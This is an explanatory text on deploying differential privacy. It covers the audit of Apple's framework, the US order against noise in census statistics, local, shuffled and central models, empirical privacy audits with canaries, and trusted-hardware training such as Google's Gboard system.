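Apple has said since 2016 that it protects its device analytics with differential privacy. It uses the local model for much of this data, so each person's device should add the noise. Apple has not published the source code for these algorithms. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, reverse-engineered the program on two versions of macOS, ran its mechanisms and checked whether the output matched the advertised guarantees.

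Five of the nine audited mechanisms did not meet their advertised privacy guarantees. These five accounted for 87% of the data collection in macOS Sonoma and 68% in the newer macOS Sequoia. One cause was that computers store numbers with limited precision. As a result, adding noise to 3 can produce some exact values that adding noise to 4 cannot, so the last digits of a noisy number can reveal the true one. Every audited mechanism that used this kind of noise failed to meet its guarantee.

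Chourasia and colleagues also found configurations in which the local noise was switched off. These belong to a system modelled on Prio, in which a device splits each value into shares for separate servers, and no server can read the value from its own share. They report that the records were exposed, before aggregation, to anyone with access to the relevant logs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes this as uploading data without any differential privacy, which could suggest a broader claim, that Apple received everyone's raw data. The failure is still serious, because Chourasia and colleagues found publicly leaked iPhone logs from which they could recover the websites people had visited in Safari and the emoji they had typed. They describe the faults as bugs and misconfigurations, and their findings do not show that Apple intended any of them.

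The audit was possible because the software adds noise on customers' own computers. A trusted curator adds noise on its own servers, where outsiders cannot reverse-engineer the program. The case also shows that the local model still requires some trust, because few people can check what their phone's software does before it sends their data.

### The order against noise in official statistics

A curator can also withdraw protection openly. On 4 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise in any statistics they publish. The order covers statistics, not model training, but the Census Bureau is a trusted curator in the same sense because it holds everyone's answers and decides how to protect what it releases.

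The Bureau had protected earlier censuses by swapping details between records, but then found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. According to Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census because, of the methods that stopped this attack, it kept the statistics most useful. The 2020 statistics were still less accurate than those of 2010, and their errors were now visible, which angered many users. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the order by citing concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

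The Bureau may now use only coarsening (such as grouping ages into ranges) and, as a last resort, suppression (leaving figures out). The order rules out swapping and synthetic data too. Dwork (2026) argues in *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other researchers, that coarsening can fail to protect people and businesses. In the post's example, two towns in a county each have one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau publishes the number of employees in the beer trade for each town, and the county totals for brewing and for bottling. Each figure combines two businesses, but someone who knows the size of one business, perhaps because it is publicly owned, can work out the other three by subtraction.

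The order does not remove the duty of confidentiality. The Census Act makes it a crime to publish data that identify a person, and under the order's own terms, any conflicting law takes precedence. If coarsening cannot make a table safe, the Bureau has to withhold it. Some of the harm may therefore fall on people who use the statistics, such as local planners, rather than on those who answered the census.

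The change came about easily, which is troubling for contributors. *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), from the health policy centre Georgetown CCF, notes that the order took effect immediately, without public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical experts. The order also applies by date of publication, so the 2020 census tables stay as they are, but answers people gave while the Bureau was still using noise could appear in new tables without it.

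Some states had a say in the use of noise through their data-sharing agreements, which the people who filled in census forms did not have. The states supply unemployment insurance records for some employment statistics, and some of their agreements require noise. The U.S. Census Bureau will keep adding noise to those statistics until the agreements change.

### Counting with and without a curator

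People accept these risks because a trusted curator needs far less noise. Suppose a million people each have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether they have diabetes, and a researcher wants to estimate the proportion of yes answers at ε = 1.

A curator who sees the true answers can calculate the exact proportion. One person can change it by at most one in a million. With Laplace noise, the standard deviation of the error is

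√2 / (εn) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁶

where n is the number of people. This is an error of about 1.4 people in the count.

Without a curator, each person can use randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Each phone reports the true answer with probability 73% and the opposite answer with probability 27%. The first probability is e times the second, so ε is 1 for each person. If 30% of people have diabetes, about 40.8% of the reports will be yes. The researcher knows the probabilities and can correct for them:

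estimated proportion = (0.408 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 0.30

The correction removes the bias but enlarges the random error, because it divides by 0.46. The standard deviation of the estimate is

√(e^ε) / ((e^ε − 1)√n) ≈ 0.00096

or about 960 people. To be as accurate as the curator, the researcher would have to survey about 460 billion people.

An error of 0.1 percentage points may be acceptable for diabetes. If the million people are a random sample from a larger population, chance alone would cause an error about half that size. But the same error would hide a disease that affects 500 people in the million, while a curator could count its patients almost exactly. This is why NIST's post on threat models describes the local model as useful only for strong signals. Apple can use it to learn which emoji are most popular, but the results for rare ones are too noisy to be useful.

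### Training with and without a trusted server

A model has many numbers to estimate, so the difference matters more. Reshef and Levy (2024), in *Private and Federated Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied M parties, such as hospitals, that each keep n records and send gradients to a central server. For convex losses, the part of the error caused by privacy is of order

√d / (εnM) with a trusted server

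√d / (εn√M) with an untrusted server

where d is the number of weights. They credit Andrew Lowy and Meisam Razaviyayn with the proof that no method can improve on these rates.

The factor of √M arises because a trusted server can add noise after averaging the hospitals' gradients, while hospitals that do not trust the server must add it before. One patient's record makes up 1/n of its hospital's average gradient, so each of these hospitals has to add noise proportional to 1/(εn). When the server averages the M noisy gradients, the noise partly cancels and shrinks to a level proportional to 1/(εn√M). If the server is trusted, it averages the exact gradients first. One record then makes up only 1/(nM) of the result, so the server adds noise once, proportional to 1/(εnM).

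The table gives both errors for a model with a million weights and ε = 1. It leaves out constant factors and uses units in which the excess loss is at most 1. With either kind of server, the limited number of records adds an error of order 1/√(nM).

| Who takes part | Error from limited data | Privacy error, trusted server | Privacy error, untrusted server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
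| 1 million people with one record each | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

If a hundred hospitals distrust the server, the error due to privacy grows tenfold, which they might accept. For a million separate people it grows a thousandfold, and the accuracy guarantee no longer shows that the model has learned anything. These figures assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so they cannot predict a neural network's accuracy. But the argument about averaging the noise also applies to neural networks, and NIST's post notes that people rarely use the local model of differential privacy for machine learning.

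Each hospital is the trusted curator for its own patients, because it holds their raw records and adds the noise. Patients therefore still have to trust their hospital, but they don't have to trust the central server.

### A trusted shuffler

Some arrangements require less trust than a curator does and less noise than the local model. In one, people send their answers through a shuffler, an intermediary that removes the names and mixes the answers before passing them to a server. The server sees how many people said yes but not who did.

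Each person then needs to add very little noise, because everyone else's noise helps to hide them. Suppose each phone in the diabetes survey gives the wrong answer with probability 1 in 10,000. About 100 of the million answers will be wrong, and that number varies by about 10. This variation is enough to hide Maria's answer at ε = 1, with δ below one in a billion. The estimate is off by about 10 people, compared with 960 for randomised response.

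But if the shuffler passes Maria's name to the server, only her own noise protects her, and her ε rises to ln(9,999), or about 9.2. Her privacy also depends on other people's phones giving wrong answers as often as they should. NIST's post describes a system called Prochlo that works this way, and explains that its safety depends on the shuffler being unlikely to collude with the server. That assumption is more believable if a different organisation runs the shuffler.

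Matching a trusted server is harder for training than for counting. Reshef and Levy describe a method by Albert Cheu and others that uses shuffling and is as accurate as a trusted server, but the computation it needs grows faster than the number of records to the power of 3/2. For a million records, it could need a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. When Reshef and Levy wrote, it was still unknown whether a shuffler could match a trusted server with an ordinary amount of computation.

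### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server learn a sum without seeing the numbers that went into it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl have the answers 1, 0 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 7 for Ann and Ben, 4 for Ann and Carl, and 9 for Ben and Carl, the server receives

- 1 + 7 + 4 = 12 from Ann
- 0 − 7 + 9 = 2 from Ben
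- 1 − 4 − 9 = −12 from Carl

The random numbers cancel, leaving the correct count of 2. Real systems let the numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single message reveals nothing.

The exact sum is not differentially private, so someone still has to add noise. If the server adds it, people must trust it to add the full amount. Alternatively, each phone can add a small share. In the diabetes survey, total noise with a standard deviation of about 5 people is enough for ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, so each of the million phones adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. If a tenth of the phones fail to add their share, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by about 5%.

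A share of noise that small would not protect anyone whose answer the server saw separately. People therefore have to trust that the cryptography works and that the other participants are real. A server that invented everyone except Maria could subtract the fake answers from the total and read hers. Chourasia and colleagues' findings about Apple concern a related weakness, since a device that adds no noise of its own relies entirely on the aggregation for privacy.

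DP-SGD needs only the sum of the clipped gradients at each step, so secure aggregation works well when phones can compute the gradients. A phone cannot do this for a model with many billions of weights. Bell-Clark and colleagues consider this a general limit of such arrangements, because anything that requires a large model has to run on a server. They add that shufflers and secure aggregation can match a trusted curator's accuracy for sums, but not for harder problems.

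More general cryptography lets servers run an entire computation on data none of them can read. In principle, this would give the accuracy of the central model without a trusted curator. But NIST's post estimates that it is usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, which rules it out for training large models. The draft NIST guidelines by Near and Darais compare ways of deploying differential privacy by whom people must trust. They treat the central and local models as established and list shuffling and secure computation as future directions.

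### The party the guarantee leaves out

The usual argument for trusting the curator is that it already has the data. A hospital needs patients' notes to treat them, and a chat service has to read a message to answer it. Randomising a copy of the data before training would make the model much worse, and the organisation would still hold the originals. The curator is also legally accountable. Census officials can face criminal charges for publishing a person's answers, and hospitals have a duty of confidentiality to their patients.

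Critics reply that the guarantee then doesn't protect against the party best placed to misuse the data. The company can open Maria's file, while a stranger with the model has to work hard to learn anything about her. NIST acknowledges in its post that many curators are not considered trustworthy, and that distrust of whoever collects the data is often a main reason for using differential privacy. When a reader objected that no serious security analysis would assume that a server cannot be hacked, the reply was that such assumptions will not always hold, and that the post states them so people can judge whether they are reasonable in each case.

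The defence is also weaker than it sounds even for organisations that do hold the data, because training gives them a reason to keep messages they might otherwise have deleted, copy them into one place and let more employees work with them. Each of these makes a breach more likely or more damaging. Laws help most against acts that someone can discover, and the table of duties shows that few failures would be visible in the model.

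A hospital that trains a model on notes it must keep anyway adds fairly little to the risk its patients already face, provided it limits access to the training copy and deletes it afterwards. The same argument does not apply when data is collected only for training. A keyboard app can work without sending anyone's typing to its maker, so collecting that text to train a model creates a new risk, which a small ε does not reduce.

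## Checking the curator: audits, proofs and trusted hardware

Outsiders can check some of what a curator claims. An auditor can attack the model to test whether it leaks more than the stated ε allows. The curator can supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the training procedure, or train inside hardware that certifies which program ran. The hardware can also hide the raw data from the curator, which these audits and proofs cannot do.

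### Turning an attack into a number

A privacy audit uses the definition of differential privacy in reverse. The definition limits how reliably anyone can tell whether a given example was in the training data, so an attack that beats the limit disproves the claim. The auditor makes up an example that is easy to recognise, called a canary, and trains many models with it and many without it. The attack then guesses, for each model, whether the canary was in its training data. If the claim is true, the detection rate is at most e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. Solving for ε gives

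ε ≥ ln( (detection rate − δ) / false alarm rate )

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) ran such an audit on published code for a method called backpropagation clipping. The code trained a network to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. Their canary was a mislabeled digit with a small checkerboard in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus the canary, and guessed that the canary was present whenever a model's loss on it was below 2.64.

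| Guesses of "present" per 100,000 models | Canary in the data | Canary not in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 4,922 | 174 |
| After allowing for chance | at least 4,491 | at most 274 |

The auditor has to use the second row, because the observed counts could owe something to luck. The chance that the true rates lie outside these limits is below one in ten billion. The formula then gives

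ε ≥ ln( (0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274 ) = ln 16.4 ≈ 2.8

This is more than ten times the claimed ε of 0.21. At that ε and the observed false alarm rate, the attack should have detected the canary in about 0.22% of models, but it did so in 4.9%.

The allowance for chance matters even more in small audits. If an attack detected the canary in one model out of 1,000 and never raised a false alarm, the raw counts would give an infinite ε. In this audit, the violation was large enough that 1,000 models would have refuted the claim with 99% confidence. Training that many takes about eight hours on one graphics processor.

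The error came from accounting for the batch size twice. The code averaged the loss over the batch, so each example's gradient was already divided by the batch size before it was clipped. The code then divided the sensitivity by the batch size as well. With batches of 4,096, this made the noise 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate.

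### How close audits can get

An audit's result depends heavily on what the attacker can see and do. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) started with a weak attacker who sees only the model's answers and tries to tell whether an ordinary photograph was in the training data. Against a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4, this attack gave a lower bound on ε of only 0.31.

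They then strengthened the attacker in stages, letting it design a malicious canary, then see every intermediate model, then insert a gradient of its own choice and finally choose the whole dataset. The last attack matched the proven ε, so that figure is correct for the worst case, and better accounting cannot lower it without further assumptions about the attacker. To their surprise, seeing all the intermediate models helped the attacker little more than seeing only the final one.

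The number of training runs limits what such an audit can show. If an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.37%, so the audit's lower bound on ε cannot exceed 5.60. By the same calculation, refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 11,000 runs even with a perfect attack, which is not feasible for a large language model.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, put many canaries into a single run instead. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and guesses how the coins fell. The auditor may skip canaries for which the evidence is unclear. If δ is negligible, each guess can be right with probability at most

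e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 850 are right. After an allowance for luck at 95% confidence, the true rate is at least 83%, so ε is at least ln(0.83/0.17), or about 1.6. The coin flips have to be independent. Otherwise the auditor would have to treat the canaries as one large group, and the guarantee for a group is too loose to test.

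Auditing with a single training run gave a looser bound. On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues measured a lower bound of 1.8 for a model with a proven ε of 4, even though they could see the weights at every step. Inserting the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Researchers have since narrowed the gap. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports tight bounds from a better choice of which guesses to count. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the best result for a realistic ε. Yes-or-no guesses discard information, so its auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step, measures how far it points in the canary's direction, and adds up these measurements over the run. The totals form two bell curves, one for included canaries and one for excluded canaries, and the distance between the curves gives ε.

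In the 10,000-step example run, with a sampling rate of 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 4, the two curves would be 1 unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 4. This separation of 0.25 standard deviations is the same as the μ calculated for the run earlier.

| Audit on CIFAR-10 | What the auditor sees | Proven ε | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasr and colleagues, weakest attack, 1,000 runs | the model's answers | 4 | 0.31 |
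| Steinke and colleagues, one run | weights at every step | 4 | 1.8 |
| Steinke and colleagues' method, one run | noisy gradients | 8 | 3.3 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues' method, one run | noisy gradients | 8 | 4.7 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, one run | noisy gradients | 8 | 6.7 |

The last three rows come from Agrawal and colleagues' own comparison. Mahloujifar's method is a 2024 refinement of the guessing approach. All three methods would catch a company that trained at ε = 8 and claimed ε = 2, but only the newest would catch it if it claimed ε = 6. The newest method's figure depends on the totals following bell curves, which Agrawal and colleagues prove for canaries whose gradients always reach the full clipping norm and don't overlap with any other gradients.

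Auditing is harder when the auditor sees only the final model. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes canary images optimised to leave the strongest possible trace in that model. These canaries raised the measured bounds to several times those of earlier work, but the gain was less consistent at low ε, where noise hides most of the trace.

### Canaries for language models

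Good canaries for text must be unusual enough to leave a trace but ordinary enough for the model to learn. Random strings of tokens are very unusual, but a small LoRA adapter may fail to learn them. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) use a language model with its randomness setting turned up to write canaries that are odd but mostly readable. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with 3,000 of these canaries mixed in and held out another 3,000 for comparison. A canary's score is its log probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log probability under the original model.

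Nobody needs to look at the private emails to write these canaries, so making them uses no privacy budget, and engineers can read them freely. The auditor can also insert a canary several times to test how well the training protects a secret that a small group shares. Repeating a real person's email this way would put that person at greater risk.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Google, ran their main tests on models trained without differential privacy. The results therefore show that the canaries are sensitive, but provide little evidence about any model trained with it. The search for memorised text in VaultGemma was a weaker check than these tests, because it counted only passages that the model reproduced.

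A curator may release synthetic text instead of the model. Mitchell and colleagues audit such text by training a second model on it and checking that model for the canaries. This can detect a canary that slightly changed the wording of thousands of synthetic emails without appearing in any of them.

### False alarms

An auditor can also wrongly accuse an honest curator. The auditor must choose a threshold for guessing "present", such as the loss of 2.64 in the MNIST audit. A common shortcut is to try many thresholds and report the highest ε. Each threshold is another chance to get a high ε by luck, so the reported confidence level is no longer correct.

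*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in many published audits and recalculated their results. The valid bounds were 5% to 93% lower. Without the correction, the audits' bounds exceeded the proven ε up to four times as often as their confidence level permits. At 95% confidence, as many as one audit in five would wrongly report a privacy violation. The error had gone unnoticed because most audits are so loose that even an inflated bound stays below the proven ε.

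Single-run audits have a similar problem when the auditor chooses the number of guesses that gives the best result. Dorseuil and colleagues say this applies to the 2023 method. An auditor can avoid the bias by choosing the threshold on separate models, as Tramèr and colleagues did with 2,000 models that they then discarded. Alternatively, the auditor can require a higher confidence level for each threshold. To keep the overall error rate at 5% across twenty thresholds, the auditor can allow each one an error rate of only 0.25%.

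### Why passing an audit proves little

A successful attack shows that ε is at least a certain size. A failed attack may mean that the model is private or that the attack was poor, and the audit doesn't show which. If the curator of Nasr and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had claimed ε = 1, the weak attack's bound of 0.31 would have been consistent with that claim, although the proven value was 4. Differential privacy must also hold for every possible example, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that another digit might have exposed the bug even if the one they chose had not.

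In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), Modi, Balaji and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that drops the most unusual examples during training. The filter compares examples only through the privately trained model, so the proven ε stays the same. But canaries are unusual by design, so the filter removes them. A wide range of audits then measured an ε of about zero, and the model lost hardly any accuracy.

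Modi and colleagues offer two explanations. Filtered training may really leak less than theory can show, or the audits may miss some of the leakage. Canaries designed to get past the filter also did worse against filtered training than against ordinary DP-SGD, but Modi and colleagues are less confident about attackers who control gradients directly. The second explanation is the worrying one for someone checking a curator, because a dishonest company could filter out the canaries, add too little noise for everyone else and pass the audit.

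Most audits also need the curator's help. Someone has to put the canaries into the training data and tell the auditor which ones went in. The tightest methods need the noisy gradients from every step, which a company would not normally publish. An outsider could submit canaries through ordinary user accounts, but would see only the final model and would not know whether the company kept the canaries. Some newer audits compare training examples with examples the model never saw. These audits don't need canaries, but the auditor still needs a reliable list of which examples were in the training data.

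Even a curator who cooperates with an audit could show the auditor one training run and release the model from another. Mitchell and colleagues recommend putting the canaries into the run that produces the released model, mainly so that the audit result applies to that model. A regulator could require this, but would also have to confirm that the audited model is the one released.

### Testing the code directly

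Someone with access to the source code can find many faults without training thousands of models. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes a test that runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every function that adds noise. The test then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and substitutes the recorded outputs for the new ones. Everything the program computes from noisy results should be identical in both runs. A difference means raw data has reached a part of the program that should see only noisy results.

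The test also compares the inputs to each noise function in the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small. This comparison would reveal an error like the one in backpropagation clipping after one pair of runs, as long as the tester picks neighbouring datasets that trigger it.

Researchers checked twelve open-source libraries, including Opacus, and found 13 privacy violations. Some came from incorrect sensitivities during data preparation, and others from steps that depended on the raw data when they should not have. Most such faults are ordinary programming errors in the code around the noise functions, whose mathematics is well understood.

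Such tests cannot show which code a company really ran on people's data.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For private training, the curator would prove roughly that it produced the model by running a specified procedure, with a specified clipping norm and amount of noise, on the dataset whose cryptographic fingerprint it has published. A regulator could check the proof without seeing any records.

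The proof shows only that the run matched its description. If the description contains a mistake, such as a sensitivity 4,096 times too small, a run that repeats the mistake will still produce a valid proof. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* makes this point and treats proofs and bug tests as complementary. The proof also cannot show that the company obtained the data honestly or that no employee has copied it.

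The computation required is a bigger obstacle for now. Researchers have built such proofs for private counts, histograms and simple clustering, but training a neural network involves far more arithmetic, which grows with the size of the model and the number of training steps. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the overhead can exceed 1,000 times even for models with about 10 million weights, a hundredth as many as VaultGemma has. At that rate, a training run that normally takes one day would take nearly three years.

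### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is much faster because it runs the program normally and relies on the chip to certify it. The chip isolates the program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever controls it. In a process called attestation, the chip also computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn which program is running, even on a computer that belongs to someone they distrust.

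The program in the TEE can then do the trusted curator's job. It reads the raw data, clips the gradients and adds the noise, while the company that owns the machine sees only the result.

Daly and colleagues at Google announced such a system on 2 October 2026, after describing it in a paper in September. Google uses it to train language models for its Gboard keyboard.

1. Google's engineers write the training program and put it into an access policy, together with fingerprints of the software that will run it. They publish the policy in a public log.
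2. Each phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs. The phone first checks that the log contains both the key service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data and uploads it. The encryption ties the data to that policy, so Google cannot swap in a different one later.
4. When a program on Google's servers asks for the decryption key, the key service checks its attestation and refuses unless the policy lists it.
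5. The program decrypts the data inside a TEE and trains the model there, with help from other TEEs whose software it checks in the same way. It clips each phone's contribution, adds noise, and releases only noisy results to Google.

The published program can also contain a limit on the total privacy loss and stop if a run would exceed it, so staying within the privacy budget no longer depends only on the company's restraint.

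If Google could restart a crashed run from any point, it could repeat a round with fresh noise and learn more from the two results together than from either one alone. The key service therefore records the last result that left the TEE, so that a run can't restart from before that release. For example, a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206 can resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

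In Google's previous system, phones computed the gradients and the raw text never left them, but their owners could not check what the server did with those gradients. In the new system, anyone can read the program that adds the noise, but Google's servers store the typed text in encrypted form. The new system is an improvement as long as the hardware stays secure, but if the hardware's security fails, more is exposed than before.

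### The Gboard test

Daly and colleagues tested an English model from the new system on live keyboards, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment.

| | Previous production model | Model trained in TEEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy loss (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Typing speed and corrections | baseline | no meaningful change |

The privacy loss, measured in zCDP, fell to a third, but ε fell by less because it grows roughly with the square root of zCDP. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the conversion formula gives an ε of about 7.5 for the old model and 4.2 for the new one. Google recalculated the old model's figure for the same noise mechanism, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

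Most of the gain comes from scheduling. Both systems use correlated noise, and they need less of it when each phone takes fewer turns, spaced further apart. Over 5,000 rounds, the old system had to allow for up to 8 turns per phone, while the new one allows at most 3, spaced more than three times as far apart.

The new system can do this because it has all the uploads before training starts and works through them in order. For an English model, it had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so a full pass took about 1,820 rounds. Training for 5,000 rounds therefore took fewer than three passes.

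For the same zCDP of 0.232, the new schedule needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, compared with 9.54 for the old one. With independent noise, going from 8 turns to 3 would reduce the noise by a factor of √(8/3), or 1.63. The actual factor was 1.85. The wider spacing accounts for the difference, because a phone's turns overlap less in the correlated noise and Google could choose a noise matrix suited to that spacing.

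Uploading is also easier for a phone than computing gradients. For the Japanese model, the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. That is about twice the number of phones the old system reached in 38 days.

Google claims no privacy benefit from random sampling, because its staff can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, though not what they contain. Hiding which uploads are used would reduce the proven privacy loss further. The larger limitation is that the system has so far trained only models of up to 10 million weights. Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors inside the trusted boundary.

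### Large models and ordinary graphics processors

Some recent graphics processors have their own TEEs. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on such hardware for cases like a drug company that wants to train on several hospitals' records without letting the hospitals see its training code. The system runs the code in a sandbox, and all output must pass through a published component that clips the gradients and adds noise. The sandbox slowed the training of a transformer by 3.6%.

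Older graphics processors, which most organisations still use, have no trusted execution environment (TEE). *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, from September 2026, reports that training entirely on a processor with a TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training for language models, and about 20 times as long for a network on CIFAR-10.

The paper splits the work between an ordinary graphics processor and the TEE. The graphics processor computes the clipped gradients and sends their average to the TEE, which holds the official copy of the model and adds the noise. Because the graphics processor could send a false average, the TEE recomputes each one with a probability of 10% after it arrives. If the two results differ by too much, training stops and the company gets no certificate. This adds only 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time for language models.

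If the company cheats in M steps and the TEE checks each step with probability p, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − p)^M

With p = 0.1, the chance of catching the cheating is 99.5% for 50 false steps, 41% for 5 and 10% for one. The system will almost certainly catch frequent cheating but will often miss rare cheating.

The two kinds of chip also round numbers differently, so honestly computed results never match exactly. The TEE has to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit by making many tiny changes. The TEE therefore keeps a running total of the differences and stops if the total grows too large.

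In the paper's tests, a few false steps did little harm. A company that used 50 of them to push its model towards a version trained without privacy gained less than one point of accuracy on most tasks and 2.3 points on one, which is little benefit for a 99.5% risk of being caught. Attacks that try to detect individual training examples worked no better on these models than on honestly trained ones.

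The worst case for one person is much more serious. A false average built entirely around Maria's record could shift the result by up to twice the clipping norm, as if the company had clipped after averaging, while the noise stays the same. The paper's theorem allows the privacy loss to be hundreds of times larger in such cases. The paper argues that a company interested in accuracy has no reason to do this, which is plausible, but an employee with a grudge against Maria might have one.

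This design also leaves the data visible to the company, because the training records sit unprotected on the ordinary graphics processor. The company's machine receives the list of examples in each batch and, once it has submitted an average, the seed for that step's noise. If the company leaked these, outsiders could remove the noise. A regulator can therefore use a certificate from such a system to confirm that the released model had the right noise, but contributors still have to trust the company with everything else. Google's system protects the data as well, but so far only for small models.

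### What people still have to trust

TEEs move trust to the chip maker. Google's system uses AMD and Intel processors. If either company's signing keys leaked, or if either company signed false attestations, a program that steals data could pass for the published one. Contributors may still prefer this arrangement, because a chip maker has no particular interest in their typing, and cheating would usually require the chip maker to cooperate with the operator.

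Phone owners also have to trust the published code and the people who read it. Outsiders can rebuild Google's software from its source and compare the fingerprints, which confirms that the published program is the one that runs, but not that it is correct. The 13 violations in open-source libraries show how long mistakes can survive in public code. Google can also load settings and its own unpublished data-processing code while the program runs, so a reviewer has to work out from the published code that neither can weaken the guarantee. Most phone owners will never read any of the code, and they rely on their phone's software to check the log properly.

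The third assumption is that the TEE leaks nothing through side channels, which are outward signs of what a program is doing, such as the length of its messages or the amount of memory it uses. Someone who runs the machine can observe some of these signs without breaking any encryption. Bell-Clark and colleagues studied the simpler counting tasks on Google's platform and listed six side channels in it. They expect some of these in any system that combines several of today's TEEs.

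Two of the six leaks have remedies. Random padding hides the true length of messages, and randomizing when the program requests more memory hides how much data it holds. Both use differentially private noise, so the curator can include any remaining leakage in the total ε. Google has added the padding to its public library. The other four leaks, including the timing of messages and the order in which a program reads its memory, are still open problems. Techniques for hiding memory access exist, but they slow the program and use more memory.

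Chen and colleagues leave such attacks out of their analysis and assume that TEEs work as promised. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known weaknesses. Their system limits the damage from a future break because its key service stops releasing decryption keys after a set period, such as 30 days. Stored uploads should then become unreadable even to approved programs, but Daly and colleagues describe this expiry as "best-effort", so it is not guaranteed.
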